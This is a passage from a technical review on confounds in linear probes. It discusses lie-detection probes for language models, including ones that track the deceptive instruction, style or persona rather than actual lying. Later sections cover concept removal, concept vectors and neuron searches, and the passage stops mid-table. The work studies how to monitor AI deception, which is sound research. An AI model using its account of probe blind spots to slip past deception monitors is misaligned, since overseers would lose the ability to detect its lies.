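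When a model writes its own answers, the label "told to deceive" may agree closely with the label "lied". Jayabahu gives a formula for how often. Suppose each question appears once with each instruction, the answers are either true or false, and the deceptive instruction always calls for a false one. Let d₁ be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and d₂ the share under the deceptive instruction. The labels agree when the model tells the truth under the first or lies under the second, so the rate of agreement is

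½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂].

Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the label for the instruction and the label for whether the model lied agreed on ½ × (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of trials. Out of 1,000 trials split evenly between the instructions, about 215 would distinguish the two labels: 59 lies under the honest instruction and 156 true answers under the deceptive one. Gemma 2 9B followed both instructions every time, so its labels agreed on 100% of trials and the data could not show which one a probe detected. When a prompt only hinted at deception, Gemma lied 3.8% of the time, and agreement fell to 51.9%.

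If every response in training data with inserted facts is true, then under the formula none is a lie, so the probe can't learn the difference between lying and telling the truth from these examples. It may still detect lies elsewhere, but only if whatever distinguishes the two instructions also occurs when a model lies.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested such a probe on cases where the instruction and the answer disagreed. When told to answer falsely, Gemma 3 models still gave the correct answer in 29–41% of cases. A probe for false answers should be unable to distinguish these correct answers from honest ones, so its AUROC should be about 0.5. The actual AUROC was 0.999 for the 4B model and 0.998 for the 27B model, almost the same as on successful lies. The probe therefore detected something about being told to deceive, whether or not the model gave a false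 answer.

Natarajan and colleagues think probes for lying detect intent. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens used. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance on deception benchmarks, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were nearly the same. They argue that changing the instruction changes the kind of deceptive intent, whereas the facts only affect what the model talks about.

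Kumar's result fits this interpretation, since a model that tries to lie and fails may still have intended to. But every new instruction also has new wording, and Noël found that wording alone can account for most of a probe's direction. These data can't separate intent from the instruction meant to produce it. Separating them would require models that deceive without being told to, or that receive the instruction and can be shown to disregard it.

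### Sarcasm, recital and translation

Researchers can also test a lie probe on text that is false but not meant to mislead. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* with two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on role-play stories whose characters had a reason to lie.

In some tests, the model completed a factual sentence sarcastically, in a game of "wrong answers only", or in the role of a medieval peasant or an alien. In others, it was given a deceptive line from a story, such as an invented excuse for late homework, and had to recite it as an actor, paraphrase it or translate it into Spanish. Gupta and colleagues counted all these responses as honest, so any response a probe flagged was a false positive.

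| Test | False positives |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements, recital | 87–100% for both probes |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the role-play probe |

These results are strong evidence against the claim that the two probes detect an intent to deceive, but it is less clear what they detect instead. The probes may have flagged sarcasm and wrong answers because the content was false, which is an error only if the probes are meant to detect intent. The peasant's answers are harder to explain this way, because the two probes disagreed so strongly about them.

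The low error rates for translation are also ambiguous. A recited line and a translated one can contain the same lie, so the acting scene may be triggering the probes. But the translations are in Spanish, and in the example Gupta and colleagues give, the model adds a note explaining its translation. They averaged the probe's score over the whole response, so the note could have diluted the effect of a lie. The alien in their example also correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood for a probe to detect.

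The tests also contain no lies told in the same styles. Sarcasm might raise every score enough to trigger a warning, while sarcastic lies still score higher than sarcastic jokes. That probe would need a new threshold for sarcasm, but its scores would still contain information about lying.

### Personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues collected true and false answers to the same questions. They had three models answer questions such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a Ptolemaic astronomer, a flat-earther or a loyal Party member from *1984*. After a language model and a person checked the answers, the dataset had 8,916 answers involving 15 personas. The researchers call a false answer a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, even when the persona would believe it.

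They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. This meant that all the false answers followed a persona prompt and all the true ones followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the two prompts apart. For this reason, they also placed both answers after the persona prompt.

Three further tests made truth conflict with another property. In the likelihood test, the prompt contained wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, so the model assigned a higher probability to another wrong answer than to the correct one. In the persona-belief test, the prompt described someone who privately held a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but might not express it. In the compliance test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. A probe that measured only truth would have an AUROC of 1 on each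 test, and one that measured only the competing property would have an AUROC of 0.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, for five of the earlier probes and a new one.

| The probe's training data | Own prompts | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
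| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Each failed at least one of the three conflict tests. Only one scored above chance on compliance, and it scored 0 on persona belief. The probe trained on instructions scored well when the prompts differed but below chance when they were the same, as expected if it mostly detected the prompt. The probe trained on different answers to the same prompt could not have learned to rely on the prompt, and its score hardly changed.

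Compliance may also explain an error that Natarajan and colleagues describe. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson was instructed to protect the company's reputation but answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The standard instruction probe marked the answer as deceptive, possibly because the model had departed from its role.

The compliance test may exaggerate the problem, though. In von Klinski and colleagues' example, the model is told to write a sum in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". Unless the required bracket varies, a probe could reverse its ranking because of the bracket itself. The answers given under a persona prompt provide broader evidence, but truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood in those answers, so we can't tell which of the two affected a probe.

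Whether a low score there is an error also depends on the definition of a lie. The persona rejects every true answer in this set and accepts every false one, so the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe would be 1 − 0.328 = 0.672 if measured against the persona's beliefs. But the probe scored 0.993 when someone held a false belief privately, so it doesn't simply follow any belief the prompt describes.

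Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on affirmative and negated facts, and on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. In those questions, the true answer is unlikely and breaks the instruction, so the probe can't use likelihood or compliance as a substitute for truth. The researchers acknowledge that its perfect scores on the conflict tests are unsurprising, since its training data had separated truth from likelihood and compliance. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on persona answers is more informative, because those questions and roles were new.

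Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Something other than the three tested properties must have reversed its ranking.

### Entropy and style

One suspected confound, the model's uncertainty, has turned out to matter less. Earlier research had found that a model's predictions have higher entropy when it lies, so a lie probe might be measuring uncertainty. Kumar tested this on four Gemma 3 models and three data sets. The correlation between the probe's score and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and its sign varied. Removing the linear effect of entropy changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004.

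This is strong evidence that the probes can separate the classes without using entropy, but weaker evidence that entropy doesn't affect their scores. A mixed score, like the one for politeness and length, could pass the same test. The correlation was as high as 0.454, so the scores in at least one of the 12 combinations could be somewhat sensitive to entropy.

Style had a much larger effect. Kumar had the models give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet, and used these to test probes trained on plain answers. For the 27B model, the average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. A new probe trained on plain answers and four of the styles scored 0.983 on the other four, which the paper presents as a recovery from chance.

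Most of that recovery came from moving the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles. Varied training data added 0.062, which was still worthwhile because it removed more than three quarters of the remaining ranking errors. Sarcasm improved the most, from 0.793 to 0.932, but was still the hardest of the four styles.

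Varied training data therefore made the probe less dependent on style, but the label was still whether the prompt had asked for deception. Kumar accepts that the improved probe may just have learned signs of a deceptive prompt that persist when the style changes.

### One lie probe or several

Researchers disagree about whether one probe could detect every kind of lie. Kumar concludes that it could not, partly because a probe restricted to the direction in which the hidden states vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument fails because an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, its weight vector, and Kumar's linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the same data. The direction with the most variance needn't be the one that best separates the classes.

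Kumar's transfer tests are better evidence. For the 27B model, a probe trained on instructed falsehoods scored 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark in which models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A probe trained on MASK scored 0.402 on instructed falsehoods. Retraining at the layer that suited the test data didn't improve transfer on average.

Natarajan and colleagues also favour separate probes. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten data sets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each data set gave 0.797.

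That last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same data they reported. The probe that scored best on one half of a data set was also best on the other half only 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the probe designed for that kind ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 by chance. Matching a probe to the expected kind of lie probably helps, but unevenly.

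*Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each probe separated lies from honest answers about the other two subjects with an AUROC of 1.000. But only the subject changed, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers. Transfer between topics is weak evidence that a probe generalizes if the format stays the same.

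Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised directions for truth. They built sets of true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and on a set that reversed the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them.

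Ying and colleagues rightly point out that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, because a probe trained on one kind of lie may rely on features specific to that kind. But a direction that works on several kinds after joint training doesn't have to reflect a feature they share. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, x, indicates truth in factual statements and is 0 in sycophantic answers, while another, y, indicates truth in sycophantic answers and is 0 in factual statements. A probe trained on facts will use x and fail on sycophancy. A jointly trained probe can use x + y and succeed on both, although neither entry indicates truth in both.

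A stricter test would leave one kind of lie out of the joint training. Ying and colleagues' results for sycophancy come close to such a test. Probes trained on factual types of truth scored 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the chat version of Llama 70B and 0.74 in the base version, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. Different kinds of lies may share some signal, but it is too weak to reliably detect a kind that the probe was not trained on.

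They also report that the similarity between two probes' directions almost perfectly predicts transfer, with an R² of 0.98. They weight the directions by the covariance of the test data, which makes the similarity equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. A probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so another probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well. The result accurately describes the pattern of transfer but offers little independent explanation for it.

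Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. In the set with reversed expectations, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition counts the false statements as lies instead. The two sets of labels are opposites on these examples, so any probe's two AUROCs add up to 1, however varied its training data. A probe that scores 0.95 under one definition scores 0.05 under the other.

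## Correlated attributes in reviews and biographies

People usually agree on whether a biography describes a woman or whether a reviewer liked the food, more than they agree on what counts as a lie. With attributes like these, a researcher can set how often the target and the nuisance occur together, train probes on the resulting data, and measure how much each probe depends on the nuisance.

### Detecting a concept that is absent

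In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) built artificial sentences from either ten number words, such as "fifteen" and "sixty", or ten ordinary words, such as "balloon" and "river". They made some sentences long by adding the word "pad" ten times. They trained a small network to detect number words in sentences of a single length, so encoding length would not have helped it. They then trained a probe on the network's hidden layer to predict whether a sentence was long.

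When length and number words were unrelated in the probe's data, the probe was about 50% accurate, which correctly indicated that the hidden layer held no readable information about length. Its accuracy rose as the correlation grew, because a probe that detects number words is right about length whenever the two labels agree.

The language model RoBERTa was also trained to recognise contradictions from examples without negation words. A probe for words such as "never", which are common in contradictions, did better the more closely the negation and contradiction labels agreed. In another test, the hidden states contained the concept, and a probe reached about 94.5% accuracy without any correlated feature. Adding one raised the probe's accuracy further, which would make a researcher more confident for the wrong reason.

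### Why a probe uses a feature it doesn't need

A probe will use a correlated feature if doing so improves its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use one even when the concept's own features already allow 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on classes that a linear boundary can separate.

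Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, one for politeness and one for length, with these values for four emails.

| Email | Politeness entry | Length entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, long | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Polite, short | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Rude, long | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Rude, short | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The politeness entry alone classifies every email correctly, with a margin of 1. The sum of the politeness and length entries does too, with a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41, the largest possible. A probe that maximises the margin therefore gives length as much weight as politeness. Padding the short rude email until its length entry is 1 raises its score from −2 to 0, halfway to the score of a polite email.

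This is a crossed design with equal numbers of each kind of email, so politeness and length are uncorrelated overall. But the emails that are hardest to classify by politeness alone are long if they are polite and short if they are rude. A crossed design may therefore fail to protect a probe from confounding if the two attributes are correlated among the borderline cases. The cruder method of subtracting one class's average from the other's would give length no weight here, because both classes have an average length of 0.

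### Removing the wrong thing

Researchers also use probes to remove a concept from hidden states, for example to stop a classifier from relying on gender. In null-space projection, they train a probe for the concept, subtract each hidden state's component along the probe's direction, and repeat with a new probe. If a probe's direction mixes two features, the subtraction affects both.

In the email example, removing the direction of the sum changes the length entry to (length − politeness)/2, which is 0 for the long polite email and 2 for the long rude one. A classifier that used only the length entry did not depend on politeness before this attempt to remove it, but now gives the two equally long emails different scores.

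To test for this damage, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the concept. A sound removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. The classifier for number words eventually fell to 50% accuracy at every level of correlation, and fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. The classifier for contradictions fell to chance at every level except zero correlation. In two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated.

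Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. When the labels agreed on 80% of sentences, the classifier for number words already depended on length by the time its accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These results undermine amnesic probing, which removes a concept from a network and treats a drop in performance as evidence that the network was using it. The classifiers in these tests had not used the concept, but their performance dropped anyway. An alternative method trains the network so that a probe for the concept fails. This method reduced the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and caused a classifier that hadn't relied on those words to start doing so.

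*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes a later method, LEACE, which provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting the concept. This solves incomplete removal, but LEACE can still remove too much. Whatever remains must be uncorrelated with the concept in the data, so removing length also alters a feature that tracks only number words if number words correlate with length.

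*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires removal to leave the covariance between the hidden states and the main task's label unchanged. This protects the information about number words that a linear classifier can use, as long as the two labels differ on some examples. If the labels are perfectly aliased, the requirements contradict each other, because the method would have to both preserve and eliminate the covariance with the same label.

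### Four pairs of attributes

Klein studied how much probes rely on a nuisance attribute in two newer language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The study used real texts and four pairs of attributes. The last column of the table gives the number of nuisance edits that passed a quality check.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Nuisance edit | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | A person rewrites the comments on the food | 86 of 210 |
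| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swaps pronouns, gendered nouns and first name | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation words | "doesn't work" becomes "fails" | 834 of 1,427 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" | 736 of 1,083 |

The target and nuisance attributes agree in 50%, 70% or 90% of the examples in each training set. At 90%, nine in ten surgeons are men and nine in ten nurses are women. This is close to the original collection of biographies, where 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women. At 50%, the design is crossed, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

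For each pair of attributes and each model, Klein trained 70 ordinary probes on hidden states averaged over a text's tokens. The probes covered seven layers and several methods, including logistic regression and the difference between class averages. He also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a probe's score changes when neither attribute changes.

An edit intended to change one attribute may change another. Two language models therefore compared each edited text with its original, without being told which was which or what should have changed. An edit passed only if both models found the target unchanged and the nuisance changed, with no loss of fluency and no other major change in meaning. For the Amazon reviews, the nuisance was checked with a word list, and both models also had to find the opinion equally strong in the two texts.

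The judges often disagreed, mostly because one was much stricter. On restaurant reviews, 94% of the edits that both judges approved were correct according to human labels, but requiring both approvals also excluded half of the correct edits. When Klein planted reversed opinions or changed occupations in edits to the other texts, at most 10% of those edits passed. The negation edits are less reliable. Two other language models classified 12% and 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact.

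### Leakage, conflict and counterfactual change

Invented scores are the easiest way to compare three measures of dependence on a nuisance attribute. Let T be 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and let N be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman.

Leakage measures how well the score predicts gender within one occupation. It is the distance between the AUROC for gender and 0.5, averaged over surgeons and nurses. Conflict is the AUROC for occupation among only female surgeons and male nurses, who go against the correlation. Counterfactual change is the average shift in the score when an edit changes only gender, divided by the gap between the average scores of surgeons and nurses in a crossed set.

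| Score | AUROC for occupation at 90% agreement | Leakage | Conflict | Counterfactual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.1N | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| T + 0.5N | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T + 1.5N | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| N | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 | Undefined |

Leakage reaches its maximum as soon as gender has any weight, because these invented scores contain no noise. Conflict changes only when gender outweighs occupation. With real, noisy scores, both change more gradually. Counterfactual change measures the weight directly, but it requires trustworthy edits, while the other two measures need only labels for the nuisance attribute.

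Each measure can mislead if used alone. The score −N ranks women above men regardless of occupation, yet its conflict score is a perfect 1. Klein therefore treats conflict as a stress test rather than a measure of validity.

### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

The next table covers probes trained at 90% agreement whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

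| Target and nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes, of 70 | Counterfactual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Opinion, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Opinion, negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |
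| Opinion, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Opinion, first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |

In the Qwen restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments on the food moved the "service" score 54–83% of the way from one opinion of the service to the other. The probes' sensitivity to food differs by a factor of only 1.5, but even the least sensitive probe depends heavily on it. Sensitivity to gender varies more than fourfold among the Qwen biography probes, and researchers can't use accuracy to choose between them because nearly all are at the accuracy ceiling. Placebo edits typically produced changes of only 0.01 to 0.06.

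The largest effects come from the smallest set of edits, but they aren't a result of the judges' strictness. Among Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, the effect for food ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 with the edits the judges accepted and from 0.61 to 1.15 with all edits.

Testing whether a probe responds to its target doesn't reveal a confound either. When people rewrote the reviews' comments about service, all of the most accurate service probes responded about as much as they should, whether or not they also responded to food.

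The Amazon reviews suggest that a probe's sensitivity to a nuisance depends more on the correlation in its own training data than on the nuisance's usual association with the target. Negation words naturally occur more often in negative reviews, whereas the first person is about equally common in positive and negative ones, so probes that relied on the usual association should be more sensitive to negation. After training at 90% agreement, however, the median counterfactual change was 0.12–0.17 for first person and 0.05–0.06 for negation. The gap partly reflects the edits, since replacing "not good" with "bad" can sharpen an opinion, which pushes the score in the opposite direction from the training correlation.

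### How the training correlation enters a probe

In a simple model, changing a nurse's biography into a surgeon's moves the hidden state by a vector u, and changing a woman's into a man's moves it by v. If 90% of surgeons and 10% of nurses are men, the average hidden states of the two occupations differ by u + 0.8v. The correlation therefore adds a gender component to the weights of a probe built from this difference.

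If u and v are perpendicular, the probe's counterfactual change is

c × |v|² / |u|²,

where c is the correlation between target and nuisance: 0 at 50% agreement, 0.4 at 70% and 0.8 at 90%. With u and v of equal length, the formula gives 0.8 at 90% agreement. In Klein's simulation with artificial hidden states, the figure was about 0.75 for every ordinary type of probe. The values for real biographies were lower, so gender may move the hidden states less than occupation does, or the better probes may partly discount it.

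Training on uncorrelated data, which makes c zero, mostly removed the directional effect. Among the most accurate probes, counterfactual change was within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon pairs, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for service and food in Qwen. Food edits still moved individual scores by a median of 0.25, but in opposite directions for different reviews, so the changes mostly cancelled in the average.

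The restaurant reviews are harder because the directions for service (u) and food (v) aren't perpendicular. Their cosine was 0.65–0.83, perhaps because both express approval. With uncorrelated data, the difference between class averages is u alone, but a food edit still changes the score because v points partly along u. If u and v have equal length, the counterfactual change equals their cosine. Logistic regression can reduce this effect by choosing weights that respond less to v, so a crossed training set protects some kinds of probe better than others.

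Weaker correlations may do little harm. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then made positive sentiment and scientific subjects coincide more often in the training data. They tested probes on two small language models by measuring how well each probe's score correlated with its own concept. The probes' performance stayed steady until the training correlation reached about 0.5, then got worse.

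Klein's results at 70% agreement (a correlation of 0.4) are broadly similar. Counterfactual change was between −0.01 and 0.14 for the biographies and Amazon reviews, though it reached 0.54 for service and food. But the measure that Mueller and colleagues use is not very sensitive. If T and N are independent in the test data, the score T + 0.3N still has a correlation of 0.96 with T. A flat curve up to 0.5 therefore rules out heavy reliance on the nuisance, but not moderate reliance.

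### Choosing among accurate probes

Researchers usually train many probes and keep the most accurate one. Klein compared this with keeping the one with the highest conflict score. He used separate data to choose the probe and to test it. He also added 35 candidate probes that used nuisance erasure. For these, he calculated the average difference in hidden states between men and women, separately among surgeons and among nurses, removed both directions from the hidden states, and trained a logistic probe.

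Comparing men and women within one occupation avoids the main error in null-space projection, because it keeps the difference between surgeons and nurses out of the estimated gender direction. The table gives the chosen probes' counterfactual change after training at 90% agreement, with the change in AUROC in brackets.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by conflict | Chosen by conflict, erased probes included |
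|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 (−0.005) | 0.11 (−0.004) |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 (−0.002) | 0.02 (−0.002) |
| Opinion, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Opinion, negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.000) | 0.00 (−0.001) |
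| Opinion, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| Opinion, first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.002) | 0.04 (−0.003) |

Choosing by conflict reduced sensitivity wherever it had been substantial, with very little loss of accuracy. When erased probes were available, this rule always selected one, and sensitivity fell further. The food effect in Qwen was still a third as large as the gap between opinions of the service, so erasure doesn't fully solve the problem. Choosing the probe with the least leakage among those with nearly the best accuracy was less reliable and slightly increased sensitivity to negation.

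Choosing the most accurate probe means selecting on a proxy, as in Goodhart's law, but this doesn't consistently favour confounded probes. Among reasonably accurate probes trained at 90% agreement, the rank correlation between accuracy and counterfactual change ranged from −0.61 for service and food to 0.38 for occupation and gender, both in Gemma. In the restaurant reviews, more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to food.

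Conflict is also a proxy, and selecting probes on it can mean giving up accuracy. Klein tried a fifth pair, with an online comment's toxicity as the target and whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The judges rejected most of these edits because swapping the group often changed the claim about it, but conflict can be measured without edits. After training at 90% agreement, every probe near the top in accuracy had a conflict score below 0.5, meaning it usually ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

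For Qwen probes that used only the last token, choosing by conflict cut the effect of the few accepted edits in this fifth pair from 0.67 to 0.09, but it also lowered AUROC by 0.156. When the nuisance helps predict the target in the test data, a probe that stops using it loses useful information, so some of this drop is unavoidable.

All these methods require the researcher to name and label the nuisance, so they can miss any nuisance that isn't labeled. The evidence comes from linear probes on two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and language models rather than people judged most of the edits.

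### Which of two features a probe learns

In one set of experiments on perfectly aliased features, researchers ran Spanish code and English prose through Qwen3 1.7B and trained a classifier to separate the two. When they tested the classifier on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted the texts by language rather than by whether they were code or prose.

They repeated this with 37 features, including tone, capital letters, medical subject matter and lying, which gave 663 usable pairs. For probes, they could summarise the outcomes by giving each feature a strength, a single number like a chess player's rating. The feature with the higher strength usually won, and strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 96.5% of the time. The probe rankings were almost the same in four other language models.

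A feature's influence on a probe depended mostly on how far the feature moved the average hidden state, as the formula above predicts. With perfect aliasing, c is 1 and the counterfactual change is |v|²/|u|². This exceeds 1 if the nuisance moves the hidden state further than the target does, in which case the probe tracks the nuisance on texts where the two conflict.

Language and altered spelling, which affect nearly every word, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, so a probe for lying trained on confounded texts would probably learn something else. Neither making the lies more blatant nor adding an instruction to the text that named the intended feature helped much. This ranking is partly due to averaging hidden states over a whole text, which favours features present in every token. Probes on the token where the model was about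 to classify the text ranked the features differently.

The most effective remedy was to break the aliasing by adding texts with a third combination of the two features, labelled by the weaker feature. Classifiers then handled the unseen fourth combination correctly in 69% of pairs. Most failures involved behaviours such as lying, where the other feature was much stronger. These experiments are informal, and an AI system did much of the work. The researchers trust the overall picture but think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong.

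## The same confounds in concept vectors, neuron searches and interventions

Besides training probes on a network, researchers search for a few neurons that track a behaviour, use a second network to find features without labels, or change the hidden states and observe the output. These methods also rely on data in which properties occur together, so they can have the same confounds.

### Concept vectors in image networks

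A concept activation vector is a direction in an image network's hidden states that separates images with a concept, such as a horse, from images without it. Researchers usually train a linear probe, keep its weights as the vector, and use the vector to explain the network's decisions. Photos of horses often include grass, so a horse vector may partly represent grass.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a concept vector could be if its training images never showed the concept. They used ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs, and 148 concepts such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They ran this probe on more images without the concept until they had 50 that it wrongly labelled as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these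 false positives from the original 50 images without the concept.

On new images, the second probe averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary one and 50% for guessing. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary concept vectors comes from spurious correlations.

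The way the false positives were chosen weakens this argument. Suppose a probe detects only politeness, but its readings are noisy. Its false positives will be rude emails that happen to have high readings along the politeness direction. A second probe trained on them will learn the same direction and do well on polite emails, even though none were in its training data and neither probe uses a confound. The result therefore shows that the second probe resembles the first, but it doesn't show what either probe detects.

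Their measure of "hard accuracy" provides better evidence. It replaces the backgrounds of test images with random images that don't contain the concept. The ordinary vectors' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. The accuracy of vectors trained to match the object's outline started lower but fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Pasted objects look unnatural, which could lower any vector's accuracy, but the outline vectors kept about two thirds of their margin over chance, while the ordinary vectors kept less than a sixth. Much of the ordinary vectors' accuracy therefore depended on the background.

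The other two proposed measures are harder to interpret. The segmentation score is the share of a vector's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. It was 16% for ordinary vectors and 23% for outline vectors, but some objects fill little of the image, and in late layers each position combines information from a wide area. Augmentation robustness measures how little a vector's score changes, relative to the whole hidden state, after flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. Every method scored above 0.9 out of 1, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change.

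### Why a search for neurons picks one of two

To find the individual neurons responsible for a behaviour, researchers often train a probe on all of a network's neurons with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute value of each probe weight to the training loss. This makes most weights exactly zero. They then report the neurons with non-zero weights as the responsible ones.

If two neurons were identical, every way of dividing a positive weight between them would fit the data equally well and incur the same L1 penalty. Real neurons differ slightly, and even a slight difference can lead the penalty to give one neuron all the weight. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, and their correlations with the label are 0.60 and 0.59. In a linear regression on standardised activity, with half the mean squared error as the loss and a penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight, the first neuron gets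 a weight of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. This accounts for 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495 of the second neuron's 0.59 correlation with the label. The remaining 0.095 is less than the penalty, so the second neuron gets a weight of zero.

If a new sample swaps the two neurons' correlations with the label, the search will select the second neuron and drop the first. A comparable L2 penalty on squared weights would keep both neurons in the first sample, with weights of 0.33 and 0.24.

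In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier claim that a tiny set of neurons predicts and controls hallucination (false or unsupported answers). They had two 4-billion-parameter models answer each question ten times and kept the questions that a model always or never got right. In Gemma 3, an L1 probe selected between four and nine of 348,160 neurons, depending on the question set. The AUROC for hallucination was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

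The table shows three of their checks on Gemma, using a repeat run for trivia. A neuron has a close substitute if its activity has an absolute correlation above 0.7 with that of a neuron the search didn't select. Overlap is the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged over five resamples of the training data.

| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close substitute | Overlap between resamples | Share also top-ranked under L2 |
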